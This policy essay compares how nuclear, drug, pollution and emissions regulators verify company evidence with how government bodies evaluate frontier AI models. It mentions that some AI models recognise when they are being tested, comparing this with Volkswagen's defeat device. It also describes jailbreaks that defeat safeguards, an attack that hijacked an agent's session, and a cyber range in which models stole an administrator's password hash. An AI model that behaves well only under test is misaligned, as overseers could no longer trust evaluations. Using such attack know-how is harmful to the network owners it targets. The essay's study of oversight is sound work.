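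In *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler requirements such as a leverage ratio, which sets capital as a share of total assets, regardless of how risky the bank judges those assets to be. But a safe loan then needs as much capital as a risky one, so banks have a reason to prefer the risky one, which pays more interest. Regulators had introduced risk weights partly to avoid this. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, chose a compromise that lets banks keep their models but doesn't let the models reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. This limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic models, even if supervisors don't detect the optimism.

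## Checks that reduce the dependence, and what they achieve

Most safety regulators can't copy the Basel floor, because a reactor or an aircraft must be either approved or rejected. They have to find out whether the company's evidence is right. They can repeat the calculation, ask for the raw data, change who hires the auditor, or test the product in ordinary use. Each check helps with only some of the gaps in a regulator's knowledge.

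### Repeating the calculation

To repeat a vendor's analysis of a broken pipe, a regulator needs its own accident code and people who can run it. In a plan for reviewing new kinds of fuel, the NRC says it maintains codes for fuel behaviour, the flow of water and steam, the chain reaction, and severe accidents. Its code for water and steam is TRACE, which Bajorek, Bernard and colleagues describe in *Development, Validation and Assessment of the TRACE Thermal-Hydraulics Systems Code* as the product of a long effort to combine the agency's older codes.

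That effort was slow. According to an NRC transcript, the agency's reactor safeguards committee supported the project in 2005 but worried about how long TRACE was taking to help with licensing. The work is also ongoing, because new reactor types and fuels need new formulas and new experiments to check them. Other countries do some of this work through an international programme. For example, Iegan, Vorobyov and colleagues tested a TRACE model of a Soviet-designed reactor for Ukraine's regulator in *TRACE VVER-440/V-213 Model Cross-Code Validation* (2021).

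The NRC recalculates only selected analyses. Its *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016), a short guide for staff reviewing new reactors, recommends this mainly when a design feature is novel, when a departure from an accepted method raises fundamental concerns, or when staff need to confirm how equipment would respond in an accident. A manager should approve the work and the reason staff could not rely on the application. Reviewers should check a sample of the applicant's cases and avoid redoing a figure that the agency has already approved for a similar design. This saves time, but it makes an error missed in one review more likely to be missed in the next.

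Staff can't decide an application on a recalculation alone. If their result differs significantly from the applicant's, they have to ask the applicant to explain, and they may base their conclusion only on information the applicant has formally submitted. This keeps the burden of proof on the company. It also means that recalculating mainly gives staff questions to ask, which are useful only if someone has time to pursue the answers.

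The NRC probably noticed an omission in several older vendor codes because it had to keep its own fuel code up to date. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well the longer it stays in a reactor, because radiation damages the pellets. Experiments at the Halden test reactor in Norway measured this effect, and the NRC added it to its code. The older vendor codes left it out, so they underestimated the fuel's temperature at the start of an accident. The NRC warned licensees about this in October 2009. In 2011 it added that including the effect could significantly raise the peak cladding temperature calculated in some of the realistic cooling analyses. The vendors had not concealed the effect, since the Halden results were widely known in the industry.

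Two reactor codes can share more than their inputs, because their developers fit formulas to the same few expensive experiments, such as the LOFT tests, and usually learned the subject from the same textbooks. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether people working separately make independent mistakes. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to one specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million inputs. Most were very reliable, but on more than a thousand inputs at least two programs failed together, far more often than if their failures had been independent. In the worst cases eight failed at once. Different students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Reactor codes are much larger and their developers more experienced, but there is no obvious reason why experience would make their remaining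 mistakes independent.

Confirmatory calculation is therefore best at exposing weak reasoning, and it reduces shared ignorance only when the regulator also pays for new experiments.

### The NRC's capacity since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* sets an 18-month limit for the final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and backs its deadlines with caps on the hourly fees the agency can recover. The NRC charges applicants for its reviewers' time, so it presumably has to find other money for any work beyond the cap. The deadline and the cost then both give a manager reason to refuse a recalculation late in a review.

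By August 2025 the agency was already planning shorter reviews. Kock and Bowman (2025), in *NRC Licensing Efficiency Initiatives Update*, reported that its new milestones were about 47 percent shorter on average than the old ones. For most licensing work on operating reactors, staff were to aim for 15 percent less time and 15 percent fewer hours of work than similar reviews had taken. The two directors also recommended asking a company to confirm the staff's understanding of a point, which is quicker than requesting more information. This saves time when the staff have understood correctly, but reviewers seldom learn anything new by asking a company to confirm what they already expect.

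The NRC also had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to *Nuclear Power* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Congress had given the NRC new powers in 2024 to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. By July 2026 it had used only the power to award bonuses, for 18 people. GAO (2026) also reported in June that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations GAO had marked as priorities a year earlier.

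Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). He also said it was meeting its fast deadlines partly because it was handling applications roughly one at a time, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. His colleague Douglas Weaver answered that the agency was changing how it licenses reactors, with more attention to risk, and was not just doing the old work faster with fewer people. The 2016 guide gives Weaver some support because it warned reviewers against recalculating simply for the sake of caution. Some of the hours the agency has cut may therefore have added little safety.

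The research office, which develops the codes, remains a separate unit after the reorganisation. NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* describes plans to "right-size" its research and use work by the Energy Department's laboratories. For some reactors cooled by gas or molten salt, the NRC has already adopted codes that those laboratories developed. At least one applicant, Kairos Power, bases its analysis on versions of two of them. Sharing a good code saves years of work, but if the regulator and the applicant both use it, an error in the code can affect both of their analyses.

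The safeguards committee used to review the NRC's safety research every three years, and could have raised this kind of concern. The rule that narrows the committee's role also ends those reviews, as The Vanguard USA reported, although the Commission can still request a particular study. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

The new rule on reusing federal test data raises a similar question. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh told senators that if an Energy Department project tests a reactor's fuel, the NRC will examine the data but is "not going to recreate that". Under guidance described in Camacho (2026), *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*, NRC staff may observe the Energy and Defense departments' own safety reviews and ask questions.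 Nieh's position is reasonable, because repeating a well-run fuel test would waste years of scarce reactor time. But the Energy Department also promotes the reactors it tests, so the NRC still needs specialists who can tell whether a test was well run. The NRC says it will review every application independently, according to FedScoop.

These figures cover staff, deadlines and hours, not confirmatory calculations, so it isn't clear that the NRC now does fewer of those calculations. The greatest danger is probably several unfamiliar designs arriving together, because they would most need recalculation and the agency would have the fewest specialists to spare for each.

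### Reanalysing patients' data

A confirmatory calculation usually starts from figures in the company's application, but drug reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) start from data on individual patients. A company that wants approval for a drug has to submit these data, including each patient's treatment, measurements and side effects, along with its report on each major trial. FDA statisticians rerun the main analysis and then change some of the company's choices to see whether the result holds. For instance, they might count patients who dropped out as failures or leave out a clinic with suspiciously good results. Companies normally write down their planned analysis before they see the results, so reviewers can also notice if a company later switched to one that made the drug look better.

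This access changed a conclusion about antidepressants for children. FDA reviewers noticed that GlaxoSmithKline had classified some suicidal behaviour in its paroxetine trials as "emotional lability", a term that also covers crying and mood swings. In 2003 the agency asked the makers of other antidepressants for details of similar events. Specialists at Columbia University then reclassified more than 400 event descriptions without knowing whether each patient had received a drug or a placebo.

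The FDA combined the new classifications with patient-level data from 24 trials of nine drugs, involving more than 4,400 young patients. About 4 percent of those on a drug had shown suicidal thinking or behaviour, compared with 2 percent of those on a placebo. Nobody in the trials had died by suicide. In October 2004 the agency ordered its most prominent warning for the whole class of drugs.

Few of the companies could have seen this in their own trials. An average trial had about 180 patients, half of them on a placebo, so these rates would produce roughly four cases in one group and two in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The FDA could see the pattern because it held every company's data and could apply one definition throughout. Outsiders without that access took much longer. A 2001 journal article on one of the paroxetine trials called the drug generally well tolerated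 and effective in adolescents. Independent researchers who obtained the trial's data published the opposite conclusion in 2015.

Raw data also allow others to check the regulator. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, read patient files from a large trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. He found heart problems that the company had not counted, more often among patients who had taken the drug. The FDA restricted the drug that year, partly because of other studies, and required an independent review of the trial. A team at Duke University reclassified the events and largely confirmed the company's original result, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013. Reading raw records takes judgment, so a sceptical reviewer can misjudge them too.

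Reanalyzing a company's data can't detect invented patients if their records are plausible. In 2002 FDA inspectors visited a doctor in Alabama who had enrolled more than 400 of the roughly 24,000 patients in a trial of the antibiotic telithromycin. They compared the trial's forms with the records in her office, as auditors would, and found evidence that she had made up many of her trial records. She later went to prison.

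The system is expensive. Companies pay the FDA more than $4 million for a typical application with clinical data, and the agency employs large teams of statisticians and doctors. The system also depends on a standard format. Trials of different drugs produce similar tables, so reviewers can use the same software and skills on each, while two reactor analyses may have little in common. Some nuclear evidence could still be checked this way. If Chubu had been required to submit all its simulated earthquakes instead of 20 from each batch, Japan's regulator could have calculated the average itself.

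### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A regulator that can't visit every site may rely on private auditors, whom the inspected company often chooses and pays. Economists ran a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to test how much this arrangement distorts audit results. Since the 1990s, the state has required highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

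Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, which they published in 2013. It covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the usual system. The economists changed three things for the others:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate that covered the cost of a thorough audit.
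- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeats.

The repeated measurements showed that 59 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while auditors working under the old system reported that only 7 percent did. An implausible number of those auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a violating factory as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference in reporting was due more to incentives than to the auditors' characters.

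The factories with reformed audits also cut their emissions by a modest average of about 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The reports had consequences because Gujarat's regulator could disconnect a factory's electricity or close it, and sometimes did so to extreme violators. In 2015 the state adopted random assignment of auditors more widely.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't establish how much each one contributed. The repeated measurements may have been the essential part, because they give auditors a reason to work hard, while random assignment and central payment only remove the reason to please a customer.

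The same economists also tried increasing the number of government inspections in Gujarat. They reported in a 2018 article that factories which received extra visits complied only slightly more often, because the regulator did not act on most of what the visits found. It punished only extreme violations and already knew where to look for many of them, so extra visits to randomly chosen factories mostly found violations too small to lead to a penalty.

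Parts of this would transfer to aircraft and reactors, since Boeing's authorised representatives have much the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. But hazard ratings are harder to check than chimney measurements, which an engineer can repeat in an afternoon with a result nobody can reasonably dispute. If one engineer rates a hazard "major" and a second rates it "catastrophic", neither the regulator nor the company can be sure who is right. Paying auditors for agreeing with the checker could then teach them to guess what the checker will write. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, and only a few firms in the world can audit an accident code.

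Central payment and unannounced repeat checks look more useful for routine work with a clear answer, such as checking a weld, a valve test or a supplier's certificates. In those cases, the Gujarat result is good evidence that honest reporting depends less on an auditor's integrity than on who pays and whether anyone will recheck the work.

### Tests that a product can recognise

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a different kind of check, direct measurement of the exhaust, because they behaved differently during the test. Government laboratories and the company's own engineers measured the exhaust accurately. In the official test, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, so its wheels turn but its steering wheel hardly moves. Software in the engine controller monitored the steering, speed, running time and air pressure. When these matched test conditions, the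 car cleaned its exhaust fully. On the road it emitted far more nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

The researchers who exposed this were trying to show that diesel cars could meet the strict American limits in ordinary driving. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put measuring equipment in the back of three cars and drove them around California. They also drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back. The Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the legal limit, and a Volkswagen Jetta 15 to 35 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California government laboratory.

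The engineers published the results in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit the cause until September 2015. Until then, it blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars and still found high emissions, and they and federal regulators threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models. According to the facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, the update also helped the software detect a test from the position of the steering wheel. About 11 million cars worldwide had software of this kind.

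The Volkswagen software should not have been a complete surprise. In 1998, seven truck-engine makers had settled with the US government over software that saved fuel on the motorway but raised emissions. That settlement helped to pay for portable measuring equipment at West Virginia University. Regulators began to use road measurements for trucks, but they continued to rely on laboratory tests to approve new cars.

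A test has to resemble ordinary use, or a good result is weak evidence of what customers and the public will experience. It also has to be hard to recognise, because otherwise the product or its operators can behave well while the test lasts. This can happen without fraud. Technicians at nuclear plants have sometimes lubricated or operated a valve shortly before its test, so the result did not show whether the valve would have worked the day before. The NRC calls this preconditioning and prohibits it when it hides the equipment's true state. Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested.

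Realistic tests are less uniform than laboratory tests, which put every car through the same speeds at the same temperature. Weather, traffic and driver all vary on the road, so a manufacturer can fairly complain that its car was tested in harder conditions than a rival's. When the European Union added road tests for new cars in 2017, it at first let diesels emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly to allow for measurement error. American regulators kept their laboratory procedure but told manufacturers in 2015 that they would add unannounced driving patterns.

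Outsiders can test a car this way because anyone can rent one, but they can't do the same with a reactor, least of all in a major accident.

| Check | Gap it helps to close | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory calculation | The reasoning behind an analysis | NRC warning in 2009 about vendor codes that ignored fuel ageing | Both sides use the same wrong input or assumption |
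| Reanalysis of raw data | Hidden facts and reasoning | Antidepressant trials: 4 percent on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, 2 percent on a placebo | Invented patients in the telithromycin trial |
| Independently assigned and paid auditors, with repeat measurements | Hidden conduct | Gujarat: false reports of compliance fell by 80 percent | No clear answer to compare, or a regulator that does not act |
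| Independent testing in ordinary use | Hidden facts | Volkswagen cars at 5 to 35 times the legal limit on the road | Rare accidents, which nobody can stage |

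## What government evaluators of frontier AI can see

Outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model the way they tested Volkswagen's cars, because it runs only on its developer's computers. A government that wants to test one needs the developer's permission or a law requiring access. The public bodies that examine unreleased models most closely, in Britain and the United States, do so with permission and have little or no power to insist. The European Union and some American states have passed laws, but these rely mainly on documents that companies submit.

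### How a test works

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that software uses to turn a prompt into an answer. Developers guard the weights because anyone who copies them has the model. Evaluators normally send the model text or tasks over a network connection and receive its output, much as a paying customer would. They can run thousands of tests this way and see the results themselves, whereas an NRC reviewer reading a vendor's fuel calculation has to rely on the vendor's results. But this access does not show them what data the company used in training or what its staff are doing with the model.

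Evaluators often get a version of a model that customers never see. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they add separate programs, called classifiers, that scan prompts and answers and block some of them. A model that refuses to plan a computer attack may still know how to do it, so evaluators need a version with these safeguards weakened or switched off. They also need a version close to the planned release, to see whether the safeguards hold. The product can still be safe if the first version gives alarming results, because the safeguards may work, but a reassuring result on the second version may last only until somebody finds a way around them.

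OpenAI described such access in September 2025, after the British and American institutes had tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said it gave the British testers model variants that did not refuse requests, internal policy documents and the reasoning of its safety monitors. They sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The American testers found two flaws that an attacker could combine to take control of the agent's session about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The company was describing its own good conduct, but its account shows that a willing company can give evaluators far more access than customers get.

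Evaluators may ask the model questions about biology or chemistry and compare its answers with those of experts. They may also measure whether people with little training do a laboratory task better with the model's help. To test "agents", models that carry out many steps on their own, evaluators need the whole record of what the model did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way, so a tester who checks only the booking will miss the mistake.

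Other testers try to defeat the safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute said that for every system it had tested, it had found a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests. But for biological misuse, experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for one model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. These times are more useful to a developer than a pass or fail, because they show whether a new safeguard made an attacker's work harder.

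Developers and governments seldom publish how many days a test lasted. When the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, they warned that they had limited time and resources, and that more of either could have broadened their findings. The results usually go to the developer first, so it can fix problems before release. Ministers and security agencies may see them too. A public report may follow, without the details that would help an attacker. Neither institute can order a company to wait for test results or to act on them.

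### Zero Energy, an evaluation from late 2026

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network of the kind security specialists call a cyber range. In UK AISI's earlier ranges, the designers had left weak points for an attacker to find. In April, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these earlier ranges, an attack on a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no deliberate way in, so UK AISI did not know whether anyone could break in.

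The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows computers are split into three separately administered groups for corporate work, management and research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections that include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that watches each machine for attacks, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped UK AISI, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

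Each model began on a machine with ordinary hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login credentials. Its goal was to obtain the password "hash" of the research group's main administrator. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on a Windows network an attacker can often use it in place of the password. The institute gave the models no advice about how to reach this goal, kept them off the internet, and switched off their cyber safeguards.

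| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, but this doesn't prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would do the same about 5 percent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). This uncertainty hardly matters for security, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

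A configuration error in the range's router weakens the result more. It let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they effectively started as intruders already inside and could reach protected services without first breaking into an outer machine. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the comparison between models is probably still valid. But the runs are poor evidence of how well the newer models can get into a company's network from outside. The institute plans to test inside and outside starts separately in the next version.

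The simulation was also easier to break into than a well-run company's network in some ways. No security staff monitored it, and the institute had turned off one Windows protection for stored credentials because it worked badly inside the simulation. Unlike most companies, it had no cloud services, real users or neglected old machines. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

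Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. The money goes mostly on people, since at the median prices all 23 successful runs cost less than $7,000 in computing, while building a harder range will take months of specialist work. Until then, the institute can tell that a new model is at least as capable as the last one, but it is less able to measure any improvement.

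OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the public version had stricter safeguards against higher-risk cyber requests. The Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* that the model had gone on sale about two weeks before the findings were made public, and that the institute had shown them to the prime minister before he spoke about AI risks on 30 November. It isn't clear when OpenAI received the findings, or how much they influenced the safeguards.

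### The United Kingdom's voluntary access

UK AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models, and with attracting skilled people while paying less than the private sector.

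Two comparisons with its American counterpart imply that its budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. AP reports that the American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, but it counts about $15 million for the American centre in 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

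In October 2026, the government announced an extra £120 million (about $160 million) for the institute, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is a little under two years of spending at the current rate.

Despite this funding, UK AISI cannot compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. As a result, in September 2026 it nearly lost its early access to the leading American models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test new models from the two companies, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. The companies were apparently responding to a request from the US government. According to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*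 (2026), the Trump administration had asked developers not to give the institute new models before release.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request. The Zero Energy results show that OpenAI shared a pre-release model afterwards. They cover no other developer, although the institute says it expects to test other companies' models on the range. A foreign government was able to interrupt the tests because no British law required them. Even with such a law, an American company under pressure at home could have delayed its British release instead of submitting the model.

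Ministers have not so far replaced voluntary access with a legal requirement. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for human control over AI on 30 November, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the 10 Downing Street release, also describes a plan for international guardrails under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. UK AISI is to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

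The institute's influence inside government partly makes up for its lack of legal power. Transformer notes that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute's work feeds into other agencies and regulators. After the Zero Energy tests, the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A regulator could hardly have changed OpenAI's model by then, but the warning gave possible victims some time to prepare.

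### The United States: more testing, less publication

The Commerce Department founded the American centre as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and has little experience of giving orders to companies.

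OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models with the centre in 2024. In May 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of those agreements from its website without explanation. The detailed terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies promised to provide, how early they would provide it, or what the centre promised in return.

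The centre had published reports on only a small number of models. One report, from September 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, one of these models complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The centre didn't need anyone's permission to run this test because DeepSeek lets people download its models' weights. Such models are the closest equivalent in AI to the rented Volkswagen, although evaluators can examine them only after release.

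In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. In August, members of Congress began asking why. AP contrasts this with the government's car-crash tests, whose results anyone can read. There can be good reasons to keep part of an AI evaluation secret, since a full account of how a model broke into a network could help others do the same. But this is a much stronger reason to withhold the method than the conclusion, and UK AISI was able to publish the outcome and the main limits of Zero Energy.

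The system cards that companies publish with new models also suggest a smaller American role. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none from the American centre. The centre may have found fewer, or it may have shared its findings with the companies in confidence, but outsiders cannot tell which without its reports.

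#### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, President Trump created a second way for the government to get access to unreleased models. Executive Order 14409 directs a small group of national security officials to build classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The order calls these "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary, and developers who take part are asked to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

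Thirty days is ample time to run existing tests. Even GPT-6 Astra's median attempt at Zero Energy took less than two days, and testers can run several attempts at once. But thirty days is far too short to build a new range after a model has beaten the old one. The order therefore suits an agency that has difficult tests in reserve. The NSA may well have them, but the classification prevents outsiders from finding out.

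In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both writes the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models instead. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money, and many of their staff can already handle classified material. The government would still make the final decision.

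The proposal would add a step to a process that has only 30 days, a drawback Liu accepts as manageable. It would help most with errors in the tests. Zero Energy's router error shows how easily a competent team can misconfigure a range, and others could learn from it because the institute disclosed it. A similar error in a classified test could raise or lower a model's rating for months before anyone noticed. A second team with security clearance could catch it without publishing anything.

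The administration also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August. CBS News reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. A company that received the framework could prepare for the tests, but the public could not judge whether the government was asking for access to the right versions of a model, or know what would happen if a test went badly.

#### Who runs the centre, and who decides

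In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the standards institute has also served as the centre's acting director. AP reports that the centre has lost other staff too.

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US AI testing agency to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told AP that by November, staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

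Some observers think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics of the move fear that political staff could soften or suppress the centre's findings, and both outcomes are possible. The White House wants the United States to dominate AI as well as test it, a double role like the Atomic Energy Commission's. Public hearings revealed the doubts of that commission's specialists, but without public reports, similar doubts about an AI model might stay inside the government.

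The government restricted models in 2026, but the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on those decisions. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and that officials delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. The centre apparently tested one of the Anthropic models only days before it went offline, and Fall briefed officials. Transformer attributes the outcome mainly to a struggle among the president's advisers and business leaders. If that is right, the government can stop a release without relying on its own evaluators, and no one has to act if they find a danger.

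The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private organisations to audit models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Neither sum would guarantee more access, since without a right to test models the centre would still need the companies' consent.

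### The European Union's legal powers

The European Commission has the broadest formal legal powers of any body that evaluates these models. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The company must also test the model for dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

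Article 91 of the act lets the Commission demand documents and information, including technical documentation about how the company designed and trained the model. If this isn't enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It may request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code.

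A company that refuses access, or gives incorrect or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers go much further than a voluntary agreement.

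Commission officials read the company's documents first and run tests if those leave doubts, which is closer to nuclear licensing than to the work of UK AISI. But a company can release a model in Europe without waiting for the Commission's approval. Most of the act's duties also apply only if a company places the model on the European market. If a developer uses a model only inside its American offices, the Commission may learn little about it until the company decides to sell it.

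A voluntary code of practice describes in more detail how companies can comply with the law. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, for each new model with systemic risk, a report on the model's dangers and the company's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the law but can choose another way to show that it does.

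There is little public evidence yet of how the Commission has used its new powers. The Commission does not have to publish its requests for information, and the act protects companies' trade secrets. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission needs technical experts to make much use of its right to inspect source code, and it is unclear whether it has enough of them. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research, industrial policy or other parts of the act. It sought outside help that year with a tender worth about €9 million for technical work on evaluating risks.

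### Reports to American states

State laws in America give officials documents about frontier models but no access to the models themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its strictest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

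Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months. This requirement is unusual, and it is useful because a test before public release comes too late to catch a danger that arises while employees are already using the model. However, the company writes the summary, and the act gives the office no power to check it by running the model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is not much for companies of this size.

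New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature and governor made it similar to California's law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A bill introduced in Illinois in 2025 would require each large developer to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety protocol. The auditor could look at internal records that British and American government testers don't normally see. But the developer would choose and pay the auditor, as under Gujarat's old system, and nobody would repeat a sample of the auditor's checks.

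The table compares the main bodies. "Undisclosed" marks terms, numbers or results that are not public.

| Body | Legal power | Access to the model | Access to training and internal use | Staff and money | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None to compel access or delay release | Voluntary, before release, sometimes with safeguards off; detailed terms undisclosed | Some internal safety material by agreement; extent undisclosed | More than 100 technical staff in 2025; roughly $80–90 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Selected results, sometimes after release |
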